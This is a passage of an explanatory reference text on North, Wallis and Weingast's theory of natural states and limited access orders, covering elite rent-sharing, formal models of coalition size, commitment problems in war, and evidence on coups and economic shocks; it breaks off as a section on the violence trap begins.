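# Natural states, elite rent-sharing and the effect of AI-controlled force

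## What are natural states and limited access orders?

A natural state, or limited access order, is a society that limits violence by reserving valuable privileges, including the right to form organisations, for a coalition of elites. Members of the coalition have a reason to keep the peace because they would lose the income from these privileges if they fought one another. The idea comes from the economic historians Douglass North and John Joseph Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast. They hold that most societies in recorded history fit the description, including Mesopotamia in the third millennium BCE, Tudor England and Russia under Putin.

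North, Wallis and Weingast first sketched the theory in *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* (2006) and stated it in full in their book *Violence and Social Orders* (2009). Their starting question, as worded in the book, is "How do powerful individuals credibly commit to stop fighting?" A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect the person who made it to keep it.

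Much earlier theory leaves this question out. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of violence, and economists, including North in 1981, have often modelled it as a single ruler who maximises revenue. North and colleagues object that such models assume the monopoly that a theory of the state ought to explain. No king is stronger on his own than all his peers together, so he rules only as long as he can hold a coalition together. They therefore treat the state as an organisation made up of other organisations, whose leaders must reach some arrangement with one another. They accept Weber's definition for the small group of modern societies they call open access orders, and deny only that it fits other societies. Gray (2015), in *Access orders and the 'new' new institutional economics of development*, therefore slightly overstates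 their position by describing it as a rejection of Weber.

### Three social orders

In this theory, a social order is how a society limits violence and, in particular, how it decides who may form organisations. North, Wallis and Weingast identify three social orders in human history.

The foraging order is the social order of hunter-gatherers, who typically lived in bands of about twenty-five to fifty people. In a group that small, everybody knows who is quick to anger and who keeps promises, and repeated dealings give people an interest in getting along. This kind of personal knowledge cannot hold a large population together. Permanent groups of more than several hundred people appeared only about ten thousand years ago.

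Limited access orders arose with farming and the first cities, between five and ten thousand years ago. Their elites control land, trade, worship and education, and only members of the elite can form organisations with the state's backing. In an open access order, anyone who meets general requirements may form a company, a party or a church, and order depends on competition and on a military that answers to the political system. North and colleagues date the first open access orders to the beginning of the nineteenth century.

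The theory puts unusual emphasis on organisations because large ones depend on the state. Two people can cooperate without outside help as long as cooperation benefits both of them at every moment. Larger ventures need promises that somebody will later want to break, and a third party, usually the state, has to enforce them. Whoever controls the state can therefore decide who gets to run a large venture. The United States had only about two hundred formal business incorporations between 1776 and 1800, but it had 4.7 million corporations in 1997.

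A comparison across countries gives limited support to the same conclusion. North and colleagues used a directory of trade and business associations to compare countries grouped by income per head in 2000. Countries below $2,000 had 2.8 associations per million inhabitants on average, while countries above $20,000 had 64. Because the comparison groups countries by income rather than social order, it shows that rich countries have more associations per person but not whether wider access made them rich.

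"Natural" here means usual. The authors preferred the word to the more literal "limited access order" because they see this arrangement as the default for any society of more than a few hundred people, and because they wanted a contrast with Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", in which there is no state. They don't use the word as praise, since in their account natural states grow more slowly than open access orders and cope worse with shocks. They also explicitly deny that their framework describes progress, so it doesn't imply that history pushes societies from one order to the next.

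### Rents, the dominant coalition and personal ties

The privileged incomes at the centre of the theory are what economists call rents. A rent is income above what a person or asset could earn in its best alternative use. In the book's example, a worker would take a certain job for $10 an hour but not for $9.99. Her employer pays her $15, so she earns a rent of $5 an hour. An observer can see the $15 on her payslip but cannot directly see the $10, because it depends on what she would otherwise have done. The rents of a general or a bishop are hard to measure for the same reason, which is a handicap for a theory that relies so heavily on rents.

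In a natural state, rents come from exclusion. A merchant with the only licence to trade across a border can charge more than he could if others were free to compete. Exclusive access to organisations also creates rents, though less obviously. North and colleagues point out in the 2006 paper that if only one firm in an industry can use the corporate form, or can get a court to enforce its contracts, it has lower costs than its rivals and earns a rent even if the market is otherwise competitive. For a lord with soldiers, the relevant rent is the difference between what his lands yield in peace and in war.

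The people who share these rents form the dominant coalition, which includes the military, political, religious and economic elites. Some of them are violence specialists, meaning people or groups whose power rests on the ability to use organised force. Most members, such as traders and priests, are not, but North and colleagues argue that each of them must ally with a military specialist in case civil war breaks out. The specialists stay armed, so force remains dispersed among several members of the coalition, and the threat of it helps hold the arrangement together.

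People outside the coalition have some protection too, usually through a patron. If another lord's men steal a peasant's cattle, the peasant can hope that the duke he follows will act. Access is limited but not closed, since talented outsiders can also rise through such followings, and even a slave in Rome could join the elite.

Privileges in a natural state depend on who a person is. A relationship is personal when its terms depend on the identity of the people in it, and impersonal when the same terms apply to everyone in a category. North and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an imaginary Duke of X. Like everyone, he has his own character and abilities, but he also has a social identity made up of rights and duties that no other duke shares exactly. A citizen of an open access order has a social identity too, but it is a standard one, shared with millions of others. Officials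 can treat people impersonally once those people have standard identities.

Impersonal treatment is harder to achieve than it sounds. The claim that natural states cannot issue even a driving licence impersonally rests on a study of corruption in India. One study of one country does not establish that for some 175 states, but it does illustrate that a rule is impersonal only if officials apply it impersonally, whatever the wording of the law.

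### Fragile, basic and mature natural states

Natural states include societies as different as the Roman Empire and modern Mexico, so North, Wallis and Weingast divide them into three types according to which organisations each society can support.

In a *fragile* natural state, the coalition can barely keep the state going. Alliances shift quickly, a bad harvest or a death can upset them, and nobody can rely on a rule lasting. *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World*, a World Bank paper by North, Wallis and colleagues (2007), gave Haiti, Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia as examples at the time. Law in such a society is simple. The book's example is the Salic law, the code of the early medieval Franks, which is largely a price list for injuries. Stealing a castrated pig cost the offender 15 solidi (a solidus was a coin), and so did cutting off another man's middle finger. Killing a count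 cost 600 solidi, and murdering one cost 1,800. The payments deterred violence and gave the victim's family something to accept in place of revenge. Because the price depended on the victim's standing, the law was entirely personal, and it did not help anyone who wanted to set up a lasting organisation.

A *basic* natural state has a durable structure, with settled ways of handling dangerous moments such as the succession of a ruler. The book's example is the early Roman Republic. In the historian Livy's account, the king's son raped the noblewoman Lucretia, and her husband Collatinus and the king's nephew Brutus drove the king out. Instead of taking the throne, they became the first holders of a new office, the consulship, which two men shared for one year. Livy wrote some five centuries after the supposed events, and much of the story is probably legend. But the yearly consulship was real,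 and it made succession a routine instead of a likely cause of war.

Consuls commanded the army outside Rome, and they kept to their term because each senator believed that the others would join him in disciplining a consul who overstepped. When Sulla in 88 BCE and Julius Caesar in 49 BCE brought their armies into the city, the Senate could not resist them. A basic natural state has real institutions, but they can fail when the balance of force behind them changes. In a basic natural state, anyone who wants to do something complicated also has to do it through the state, as in the socialist countries of the twentieth century, where nearly every organisation was part of the ruling party. The World Bank paper lists Burma, Cuba and North Korea as basic natural states.

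A *mature* natural state can support elite organisations outside the state's immediate control. This requires a more developed body of law, since a company or a chartered town must be able to make contracts, go to court and hold property with some security against the ruler. In 2007, North and colleagues classed India, South Africa and most of Latin America as mature natural states.

The French city of Lille had such security in ordinary times, but not when the king urgently needed money. Louis XIV conquered the city in 1667 and confirmed its ancient privileges in a treaty. The town government had a legal identity separate from the people who ran it, and it could borrow more cheaply than the king. So when the crown needed money, it created new municipal offices that the town council had to buy with borrowed funds. In 1726 the city paid 703,300 livres to have Louis XV confirm the same privileges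 again, and the townspeople regarded this payment as a breach of those privileges.

The three types differ by degree. North and colleagues call them general categories and warn against treating them as ideal types with exact borders. They argue that the Roman Empire moved back and forth between basic and mature for four hundred years. Societies can also regress, as Germany did in the 1930s when the Nazis forced independent organisations into close ties with the state. In 2009 they thought that Bolivia, Venezuela and Russia were regressing too.

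The framework is meant to classify natural states by their institutions rather than their outcomes. If fragile states were defined as violent ones, their fragility could not explain their violence. But the framework describes a fragile state as one that can barely sustain itself in the face of violence, which already partly describes an outcome.

### How many open access orders there are

The book's preface classifies "perhaps 25 countries", with 15 percent of the world's population, as open access orders, and the other 175, with 85 percent, as natural states. These figures date from 2009 and rest on the authors' judgement, not on a measurement.

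In *Measuring open access orders*, Murphy (2023) scored countries out of 100 by combining existing indices of economic freedom, liberal democracy and state capacity. He used the harmonic mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an ordinary average of 70 but a harmonic mean of 54. Excellent administration therefore cannot make up for weak democracy, which is why Singapore scored only 62. With the threshold at 80, Murphy counted 35 open access orders among 161 countries in 2020.

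Murphy admits that any threshold is arbitrary. Italy falls just above his, and Cyprus and Romania fall just below. This fits poorly with the 2006 paper, in which North and colleagues call the two orders "demonstrably and discontinuously different", because a gap that sharp should leave few countries near the line. But Murphy's index combines three proxies and does not measure access to organisations directly, so it could easily blur a real break. The evidence does not settle whether there are two kinds of society or one continuous scale. Gray objects instead that the division still uses competitive markets without rents as the standard for judging every actual society.

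North, Wallis and Weingast describe their work as a conceptual framework. They say that they offer no formal model from which explicit tests would follow, and they present their historical cases as illustrations. They do make a few general predictions. One is that all natural states control trade, which a historian could in principle refute by finding a natural state that did not. Another is that all natural states limit access to organisations, which no historian could refute because a society that did not limit access would not count as a natural state.

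## How does sharing rents keep armed elites from fighting?

North, Wallis and Weingast use a simplified story about two armed neighbours to explain how sharing rents can keep armed elites from fighting. The story, which appears in both their 2006 paper and their 2009 book, is meant to show how a promise of peace can be believable when no third party can enforce it. They don't present it as history, because too little evidence survives about how the first states arose.

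### Two armed neighbours

Imagine a region with many small groups and no government or army. Everyone must be ready to defend what they have by force, but a few people specialise in violence. Two of these specialists live near each other. Each protects a small group of followers and sees the other as his greatest danger.

If two armed men agree to disarm, whoever puts down his weapons first risks being killed, so neither does. Each expects the other to keep fighting, which makes fighting his own best choice. Economists call this an equilibrium, meaning that neither man can do better by changing his behaviour alone.

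The specialists in violence keep their weapons but divide the region, and each recognises the other's control of the land, workers, resources and trade on his side. Farms and markets produce more when nobody raids them, so each man collects more in peace than he would in war. If he attacks, he loses this extra income, which is his rent from peace.

Each man can now believe the other's promise not to fight, because he can see what the other earns from peace and would lose by fighting. The book stresses that these gains must be tangible and clear to both. If a specialist hid his earnings from peace, however large, his neighbour would have no reason to trust him. A single large payment would not work either, since money already in hand gives nobody a reason to keep the peace next year. The income has to continue for as long as the peace lasts and stop when it ends.

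Both men stay armed. If one gave up his weapons, the other could take his land with little loss, so the prospect of a damaging war would no longer deter him. Each also needs soldiers to keep his own followers in line. In the 2006 paper, North and colleagues add that the two must be strong enough together to keep other violence specialists out. Newcomers would want a share of the rents, which could leave each share too small to be worth keeping the peace for.

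The bargain limits violence without ending it. North and colleagues quote an October 2006 report in *The Economist* on the coming elections in Bangladesh. One party admitted giving its supporters staves for battles with its rival, and politicians were buying bullet-proof vests. North and colleagues treat this as normal competition in a natural state, not as a sign that the state had collapsed.

### What peace and fighting are worth

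The following numerical example is this reference's own illustration. North, Wallis and Weingast give no formula.

Each specialist earns r = 10 a year in peace. He cares less about future income than present income, and a discount factor of d = 0.9 means that he values 10 next year as much as 9 today. If peace lasts indefinitely, it is worth

r/(1 − d) = 10/0.1 = 100.

If he attacks, he has a chance p = 0.5 of winning. The winner takes both territories but collects only W = 18 a year from them instead of 20, because the war has damaged them. Each year there is also a chance q = 0.2 that a new rival ends his rule. The loser gets nothing, and the war costs the attacker c = 10 whether he wins or loses. Fighting is therefore worth

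pW/(1 − d(1 − q)) − c = 9/0.28 − 10 ≈ 22.

The winner discounts each later year and may lose power before it arrives, so each year's income counts for only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 as much as the previous year's. The 0.28 is 1 − 0.72. Peace is worth more than four times as much as fighting. A surprise attack would not change the decision, because even if it raised the attacker's chance of winning to 0.9, fighting would be worth only about 48.

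This fits a claim in the 2006 paper that a winner who takes everything is often worse off than if he had not fought. But North and colleagues concede in a footnote that if the winner could be sure no new rival would emerge, he would do better to defeat his neighbour, impose peace and keep all the gains. They answer that another violence specialist always arises. The table changes only the two relevant numbers in the example, and peace is worth 100 in every row.

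| Chance of winning | Yearly chance that a new rival ends the winner's rule | Value of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 22 |
| 100% | 20% | 54 |
| 50% | 0% | 80 |
| 100% | 0% | 170 |

A specialist should not attack when new rivals are likely to appear, even if he is certain to win. If new rivals are impossible, he should attack when his chance of winning is above about 61 percent. Two evenly matched specialists would therefore still have no reason to fight, because war is costly and damages the land.

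The formula also favours peace by assuming that rivals threaten the winner but never the two neighbours. This follows the footnote, in which two armed partners have enough combined power to stop newcomers from establishing themselves. If newcomers were just as likely to end the peace, peace would be worth only 10/0.28, or about 36, and a specialist certain to win should attack. North and colleagues give no evidence that two suspicious neighbours deter newcomers better than one ruler who holds both territories. The claim that another specialist always arises is also empirical. It depends on how hard it is to monopolise force, which new weapons could change.

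People can also fight over rents. *Factional Conflict and Territorial Rents* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2016) models factions that compete for territories whose rents come from market power. In the model, adding factions makes conflict more frequent but less intense, so expected violence can rise or fall.

The neighbours are deterred from fighting by the part of their income that a war would destroy or put at risk. If war in the example did no damage (W = 20), cost nothing and attracted no new rivals, fighting at even odds would be worth exactly 100, the same as peace. Large rents therefore do not prevent war if the winner can take them over. An oil well that works equally well under a new owner gives its holder's enemies a reason to attack, while a trading network that collapses when war begins gives them much less of one.

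### Why organisations are the most important rent

The two specialists need other people to help collect their rents. In the earliest states, priests and politicians gathered what people produced and redistributed it. A specialist might also give one trader the exclusive right to trade across the border between the territories, so that the trader wants the specialist to stay in power. When leaders make similar grants for worship, justice and education, they create a wider elite whose members all lose something if the arrangement fails.

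North, Wallis and Weingast count the right to form organisations that the state will support among the most valuable of these grants. The right shuts out competitors and also makes its holder more productive, as in the earlier case of the only firm with access to the corporate form. Unlike a monopoly alone, it therefore increases the total income the coalition can share.

Organisations also give the coalition a way to discipline its members. A merchant company depends on courts to enforce its contracts, so it loses much of its value if the coalition behind the courts breaks up or withdraws its support. A lord who rebels, by contrast, may keep his land if he wins his battles. Because fighting destroys the company's rents, they are better at keeping the peace than gold or captured land. Many elite organisations also combined several functions. The feudal manor organised farming, justice, landownership,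 education and religion, so a lord who risked his manor risked all of these.

The same reasoning explains why people outside the elite can trust their patrons. A patron protects his client in return for part of the client's harvest, and each has a reason to keep his word if he values their future dealings. The coalition strengthens the patron's promise, because he loses his followers' payments if he abandons them and may also lose his place among the elite, which depends partly on how many people he can mobilise. Clients gain some security but few of the rents. The book compares these networks to drug gangs, in which many dealers live with their mothers because only the people near the top earn much.

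### The double balance

The elite's organisations can rely on the state to enforce their agreements, but no higher authority can enforce the agreements within the coalition itself. Its members must therefore always find it worthwhile to stay. This requires what North and colleagues call the double balance, in which the distribution of political power and violence potential (how much damage each group could do if it fought) corresponds to the distribution of economic power.

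A mismatch between military power and income is dangerous in either direction. A general who commands a third of the army but receives almost no income has little to lose by fighting. A rich landowner with no armed allies has a lot to lose but cannot stop anyone from taking it. The balance is double because interests have to balance within both the political and economic systems, and the incentives in the two systems also have to be compatible.

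The 2006 paper uses the same name for a broader claim, that political and economic systems tend to be either both open or both limited. North and colleagues infer that a fundamental change in one will not last without a fundamental change in the other, and that this helps explain why aid donors have not found a way to produce development through small policy changes. The story of the two neighbours supports the narrower claim about strength and income, but it does not show that a country with open elections must also open its markets.

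The 2006 paper allows for an imperfect match between each member's share and his strength, and the numerical example shows why. Fighting is worth 22 to each neighbour, so each prefers peace as long as it gives him more than about 2.2 a year. They could split their combined income of 20 very unequally, with 17 for one and 3 for the other, and still keep the peace. If no new rival could ever arise, fighting would be worth 80, and each would insist on at least 8. The less a winner has to fear from later rivals, the more closely the shares must match the balance of force, and the more often the coalition has to renegotiate them as its members grow stronger or weaker.

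### Olson's stationary bandit

The best-known alternative account begins with a single ruler. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson contrasted roving bandits with stationary ones. Roving bandits steal what they can and move on, which leaves people with no reason to invest or produce. A stationary bandit settles in one place, monopolises theft and turns it into taxation. Because he takes a share of everything people produce, he gains when they produce more, which gives him what Olson called an encompassing interest in his territory. He therefore limits his taxes and pays for public order.

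Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. The warlords taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. But Feng also suppressed bandits and defeated the fairly large army of a roving bandit known as White Wolf, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. The benefit depends on the ruler's security. Olson notes that a ruler who expects to lose power soon gains more by confiscating an asset if it is worth more than the taxes it would bring him before then.

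In both theories, violent people restrain themselves to protect their future income. Olson's ruler does so because his subjects will produce less if he takes too much, whereas the elites of a natural state do so because of what they would lose by fighting each other. Olson's theory can therefore explain why Feng did not strip his peasants of everything, but not why Feng's officers obeyed him instead of replacing him. This is why North and colleagues call it "inherently flawed" to model the state as a single actor. In the case of the two neighbours, Olson's theory begins after one of them has won and stopped worrying about new rivals.

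The rent-sharing argument also assumes that rulers mainly want revenue. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximisers. The objection also applies to North and colleagues, because a leader who cares more about ideology or glory than income will not be much deterred by losing his rents.

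### Rents as the price of order

Economists usually regard the rents that governments create as waste. A monopolist sells less at a higher price, and businesses spend money competing for privileges instead of producing something. On this view, the obvious remedy is to abolish the privileges.

North, Wallis and Weingast agree that limited access holds an economy back, but they think it is a mistake to compare it with open competition, because abolishing a monopoly in a natural state may lead to fighting instead. A reformer who opens a port to all traders, for example, may remove an armed faction's main reason for keeping the peace. Similarly, they say that patronage networks look simply corrupt to people in open access societies, who tend to miss how these networks help contain violence.

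Rents also exist in open access orders, where the hope of earning them encourages people to innovate. Someone who invents a better product earns a rent until competition gradually removes it. The rents of a natural state hold the coalition together only as long as competitors stay out.

People could use this defence to excuse almost any privilege. Suppose that a president's cousin holds a monopoly on cement. His rent helps to keep the peace only if he, or an armed ally who shares in it, could start a fight and would lose the money by doing so. Otherwise it is the waste that the usual view describes. The framework provides no measure that would show which case applies, and rents are hard to observe. North and colleagues also go too far when they write that the natural state makes every member of society better off by reducing violence. Less violence may well benefit most people, but that does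 not show that everyone, including those whom the elites enslaved, gained.

### How large can the coalition grow?

A coalition becomes stronger when it admits more members, but the new members want rents. Unless they bring new sources of income, everyone's share falls. Membership is then worth less, so the threat of expulsion is weaker. North and colleagues conclude that coalitions limit their own size. If a coalition grows too large, a group of its members may also push out the rest and take the state.

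The earlier example gives a rough idea of the limit on the coalition's size. Suppose the total rent is 20 a year and each possible member could get the equivalent of 2.2 a year by fighting. Nine equal members would receive just over 2.2 each and keep the peace, but ten would receive only 2 each and would not. In practice, the value of fighting would probably change as the coalition grew, so the calculation shows why there is a limit but not exactly where it falls.

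This reasoning assumes that violence specialists want to join if the coalition will accept them. *The economics of violence in natural states* (van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel, 2016) drops that assumption in a formal model. Each specialist either joins the elite coalition or operates outside it as a warlord. Coalition members protect one another's income and agree on a tax rate for the production they control. Warlords have no secure hold on anything, so they take everything they can reach. Ordinary producers then decide how hard to work, knowing how much they will lose. Specialists keep switching sides until both choices are equally profitable.

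With e coalition members and w warlords, the coalition controls this share of production:

θeᵐ/(θeᵐ + wᵐ).

Here θ, which is at least 1, measures how much better the coalition fights because its members cooperate. The exponent m lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much numbers matter in a conflict. Another number, α, also between 0 and 1, gives the percentage by which output rises when producers work 1 percent harder. The coalition's best tax rate is 1 − α, so it taxes lightly when output depends strongly on effort. In that respect, the coalition behaves like Olson's stationary bandit and the warlords behave like his roving ones. The number of members for each warlord settles at

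e/w = ((1 − α)θ)^(1/(1 − m)).

Under this formula, a lower tax rate makes coalition membership less profitable, so more specialists become warlords. If θ = 2, m = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the coalition taxes at 50 percent, half of the specialists join, and the coalition and the warlords together take 67 percent of production. If α is 0.8 instead, the tax rate falls to 20 percent, but only about 14 percent of specialists join. The two groups still take 64 percent, so producers keep only slightly more of their output.

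Better cooperation within the elite has a much larger effect. If θ rises from 2 to 4 while α stays at 0.8, 39 percent of the specialists join and the total taken falls to 39 percent. Van Besouw and colleagues conclude that natural states are rigid and that fighting between coalitions and warlords is a permanent feature of nearly all of them. They think this is most visible in parts of sub-Saharan Africa.

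That conclusion depends partly on the model's assumption that fighting does not directly destroy output. The model's designers say that adding such damage would reduce total production without changing their main results, which is reasonable if the damage reduces everyone's income in proportion. But the two neighbours keep the peace because a man who starts a war damages his own income. The model is therefore a better guide to a country with dozens of small armed groups, where each group bears little of the damage it causes. If a few large factions would bear most of the damage, the story of the two neighbours fits better.

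Van Besouw and colleagues contrast the claim that coalitions want to stay small with the work of Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, who studied power-sharing in African governments and argued that members generally gain from a larger coalition. In the model, either can be true. With 50 specialists, α = 0.65 and θ = 2, about 19 join when m is 0.3, and the members would be better off with fewer. When m is 0.7, numbers matter more in a conflict and the members would gain from having more allies. But only about 12 specialists join, because the rest earn more as warlords and the coalition, though it can exclude people, cannot force them to join.

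Members may also fight over how to divide the taxes. When the researchers add this possibility, fewer specialists join, because they expect to spend part of their income defending their share. Each member's spending on this struggle first rises and then falls as the coalition grows. A larger coalition collects more to fight over but also has more competitors, which reduces what each can expect to win.

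### Organisations that elites did not create

In *Understanding the economics of limited access orders*, van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw (2016) use the history of medieval Europe to dispute the claim that only the coalition can support organisations. If the claim were true, the coalition would control the most important rent in the society. From the eleventh century onwards, merchants, craftsmen and peasants in Western Europe founded thousands of guilds, town and village communities and charities. These bodies had their own courts and officials, so they could often enforce their rules without a ruler's help.

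Van Bavel and colleagues also consider eighteenth-century Lille a poor example of how much towns depended on kings, because the great age of independent towns was long over and the French crown had recently conquered the area. Towns in Italy and the Low Countries had sold annuities in their own names since the thirteenth century. Buyers would probably not have accepted these from an organisation they did not expect to last. Some towns could also defend themselves. At the Battle of the Golden Spurs in 1302, militias from Flemish guilds, towns and villages defeated a French royal army that included 2,500 knights.

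An extension of the model compares organisations founded by producers with those created by elites. Elite organisations increase θ, the coalition's advantage in fighting warlords. Producers' organisations protect part of producers' output from both elites and warlords. Both kinds raise production and reduce the share that armed men take, but elite organisations have a diminishing effect as they grow, while producers' organisations have an increasing one.

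The model may also explain why armed elites put up with guilds and free towns, which help producers protect part of their output. As the protected share rises from a low level, producers work harder, and the elites' income rises along with production. Beyond a certain point, further increases in the share reduce the elites' income, which would fall to zero if producers could protect everything.

Van Bavel and colleagues note that recent estimates of income per head show the strongest medieval growth in Italy and then in the Low Countries, where independent organisations were also strongest. But prosperous merchants may have been better able to win independence for their towns, so the estimates do not show whether growth or independence came first. From the fifteenth century, princes could pay for larger armies and subdued many towns, and the leaders of other towns joined the elite. Some towns,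 such as Florence, also used force to take wealth from the surrounding countryside.

North and colleagues could reply that a town able to defeat a king's army had in effect joined the dominant coalition, since they define elites as the people who share power in that coalition. This reply protects the theory by making it harder to test, because any group strong enough to organise without the elite's permission would then count as part of the elite. The medieval towns still show that a coalition's control over organisations depended on its military advantage over the people it excluded, which the coalition in Flanders lacked in 1302.

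## Why do these bargains break down, and why do they hold back growth?

Two armed neighbours keep the peace only while each man's income roughly matches his strength, and strength changes. North, Wallis and Weingast therefore describe natural states as stable but not static. The members of the ruling coalition and their shares keep changing, sometimes through war. When a coalition collapses, the people who restore order usually build another one that also shares out privileges, so the society remains a natural state.

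### Shocks and renegotiation

Many events can change who is strong. North and colleagues list shifts in relative prices, climate disasters, bumper harvests, new technology and newly hostile neighbours. Leaders also make mistakes, and their policies have unforeseen effects. If the price of copper rises, for instance, a lord with a copper mine can hire more soldiers. He will probably ask for a larger share of the coalition's rents, and he may fight if the others refuse.

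In principle the coalition can always adjust peacefully. In the earlier numerical example, if no new rival can arise, each neighbour earns 10 a year, so peace is worth 100 to him, while fighting at even odds is worth 80. If one man's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, fighting becomes worth 134 to him and 26 to his neighbour. The stronger man will then keep the peace if he gets at least 13.4 a year, and the weaker one if he gets at least 2.6. They have 20 a year to divide, so many settlements would suit both.

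War can still follow if the weaker man misjudges his neighbour. If he thinks the neighbour has only a 60 percent chance of winning, he will calculate that fighting is worth 98 to the neighbour and that 10 a year is still enough to prevent an attack. The neighbour, who knows his own strength better, attacks. He could have said how strong he was, but a man who was bluffing would have made the same claim. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon described this problem as one of the main reasons rational opponents fight wars that both would rather avoid.

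Privileges are also hard to divide because they often belong to a particular person's rank or office, such as a bishopric. North and colleagues argue that small adjustments may therefore be impossible. The coalition must then either leave a mismatch in place or redraw much of the arrangement at once.

The book lists Nigeria's war with Biafra as a case where such negotiations failed. Nigeria's eastern region declared independence as Biafra in May 1967, after months of talks between its military governor and the federal government, and surrendered in January 1970. The region had much of the country's oil, so the two sides were arguing over revenue as well as power. But North and colleagues only list the case, without showing that either side misjudged the other's strength. The massacres of Igbo people in northern Nigeria in 1966 also gave many easterners a reason to secede that had little to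 do with rents.

### Fighting before power shifts

Groups can also go to war even when they agree exactly on how strong each of them is. Suppose the man with an 80 percent chance of winning knows that his chance will fall to 10 percent next year because his neighbour is raising an army. A promise of 14 a year for ever would be worth 140 to him, more than the 134 he expects from fighting. His neighbour would also prefer this deal to being attacked now.

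The neighbour cannot make the promise believable. From next year he will have a 90 percent chance of winning a fight, so fighting will be worth 152 to him and he will accept no less than 15.2 of the 20 each year. That leaves at most 4.8 a year for the man who is losing strength. Even if the weakening man took the whole 20 this year, peace would be worth at most 20 + 0.9 × 48, or about 63, to him, which is less than he can expect from attacking now.

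*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general argument. To avoid war, a side that is weak now but gaining power must promise its opponent at least as much as the opponent could get by fighting. Once the rising side is strong, it may want to break this promise, and it certainly will want to if power shifts far and fast enough. The opponent foresees this and fights while it is still stronger. War can therefore break out without either side making a mistake, because nobody can hold the rising side to its promise.

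Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power cause all three kinds of commitment problem that Fearon had described. The first is the preventive war in the example. The second is a pre-emptive attack, which becomes tempting when whoever strikes first gains a big advantage. In the third, the two sides bargain over something that will itself make its owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Control of the capital's garrison could similarly strengthen whoever holds it within a natural state. A ruler who gives it to a rival may keep the peace this year, but the rival can then demand more next year.

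The danger depends on how long a victory lasts. If new rivals overthrow a winner with a 20 percent chance each year, as in the first version of the example, fighting is worth only about 41 to the man who is losing strength. After taking the whole 20 this year, he would keep the peace for as little as 2.4 a year afterwards. His neighbour would accept 4.8, so the 20 available each year is easily enough to satisfy both. An early attack would also only postpone the problem if the loser could rearm within a few years.

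### How dictators lose power

Powell's argument about rival powers also applies to a ruler and his allies. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik points out that most dictators cannot rule alone. They share power with generals, party officials or other elites, but no independent authority can enforce the agreement. The allies' only real protection is their threat to remove the dictator if he takes more than his share.

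The threat of rebellion is imperfect because a rebellion may fail. A dictator can therefore increase his power in steps, perhaps by replacing one commander at a time, and his allies may accept each step because resisting is risky. Each step makes a later rebellion less likely to succeed, so the allies, like the weakening neighbour, may have to act early or lose the chance.

Svolik collected data on all 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day and lost it by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He could establish how 303 fell. Regime insiders removed 205 of these, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers carried it out, so his count of coups includes Leonid Brezhnev's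 replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

These numbers support the view that elites are more dangerous to a ruler than the public is. They exclude rulers who died naturally or left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession, so they do not mean that insiders removed two-thirds of all dictators. They also do not show how often the insiders were quarrelling over rents. Some of these removals renegotiated the bargain rather than ending it. The Soviet ruling party, for example, stayed in power when Khrushchev fell.

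A few dictators escape their allies' control. Svolik calls them established autocrats, and his examples include Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi. None of them fell to his inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign occupier brought down Saddam and a popular uprising brought down Qaddafi. These cases qualify the claim by North and colleagues that a ruler is never stronger than all his peers together. Svolik expects such rulers to be rare but to appear in every kind of dictatorship. Councils that meet regularly under known rules, such as China's Politburo Standing Committee, make these autocrats less likely, because allies can notice early when a ruler tries to take more power and are less likely to react when he isn't trying to.

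### Do shocks cause violence?

It is hard to show that economic shocks cause political violence, because violence also damages economies. In *The Logic of Political Violence*, Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson dealt with this by looking for shocks that fighting could not have caused. They began with a model in which a government and an opposition each decide how much to spend on armed force. The winner takes over the government's revenue, spends some of it on public goods and divides the rest between the two groups. Political institutions set the loser's share of that remainder, from zero to one half.

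The incentive to fight depends on the ratio

Z = (R − G)/w,

where R is government revenue, G is spending on public goods and w is the wage, which determines what it costs to use people as soldiers. At low values of Z there is peace. At higher values the government uses force against the opposition, which does not fight back, and at still higher values there is civil war. If institutions guarantee the loser close to half of the money, nobody gains much by winning, and peace holds whatever the value of Z.

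Besley and Persson tested this on data from 1950 to 2006. They counted a country as having a civil war if a conflict between the government and a domestic opponent had killed more than 1,000 people, and as repressive if the government purged its opponents without a civil war. Their two shocks were natural disasters, such as floods, landslides or extreme temperatures, and temporary seats on the United Nations Security Council, which tended to attract foreign aid during the Cold War. They compared each country with itself in other years and allowed for worldwide changes from year to year.

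Political violence was about 2.4 percentage points more likely in a year with a natural disaster, and civil war was 2.9 points more likely. Civil war was under way in just over 10 percent of the country-years in the sample. A Security Council seat during the Cold War raised the probability of violence by only about 2.4 points compared with having no seat. The gap between Cold War seats and later ones was nine points, mostly because later seats were associated with a probability of violence 6.6 points lower than having no seat.

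Besley and Persson found these effects only in countries with weak limits on the executive. They classed 26 countries as having strong limits, and those countries were at peace in 93 percent of years, compared with 77 percent for the others. They may have missed an effect in the 26, because civil wars there were too rare to allow precise estimates. None of the 26 that sat on the Security Council had a civil war in the period, so nobody could estimate how a seat affected that risk. The list also differs from North and colleagues' list of open access orders. It includes South Africa, which North and colleagues classed as a natural state, and omits France.

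Aid seems to explain most of the results. Disasters had no clear effect on income per head, but they increased aid by about 11 percent, and a 10 percent increase in aid was associated with roughly two percentage points more violence. Aid goes to whoever controls the government, so a faction can capture it by winning, like the oil well in the earlier comparison.

### The violence trap

Limiting entry makes natural states poorer, and Cox, North and Weingast (2019) argue in *The Violence Trap* that it also makes later wars more likely. If so, it is harder to justify the lost income as a way to keep the peace. Their argument depends on how war affects different kinds of economy.

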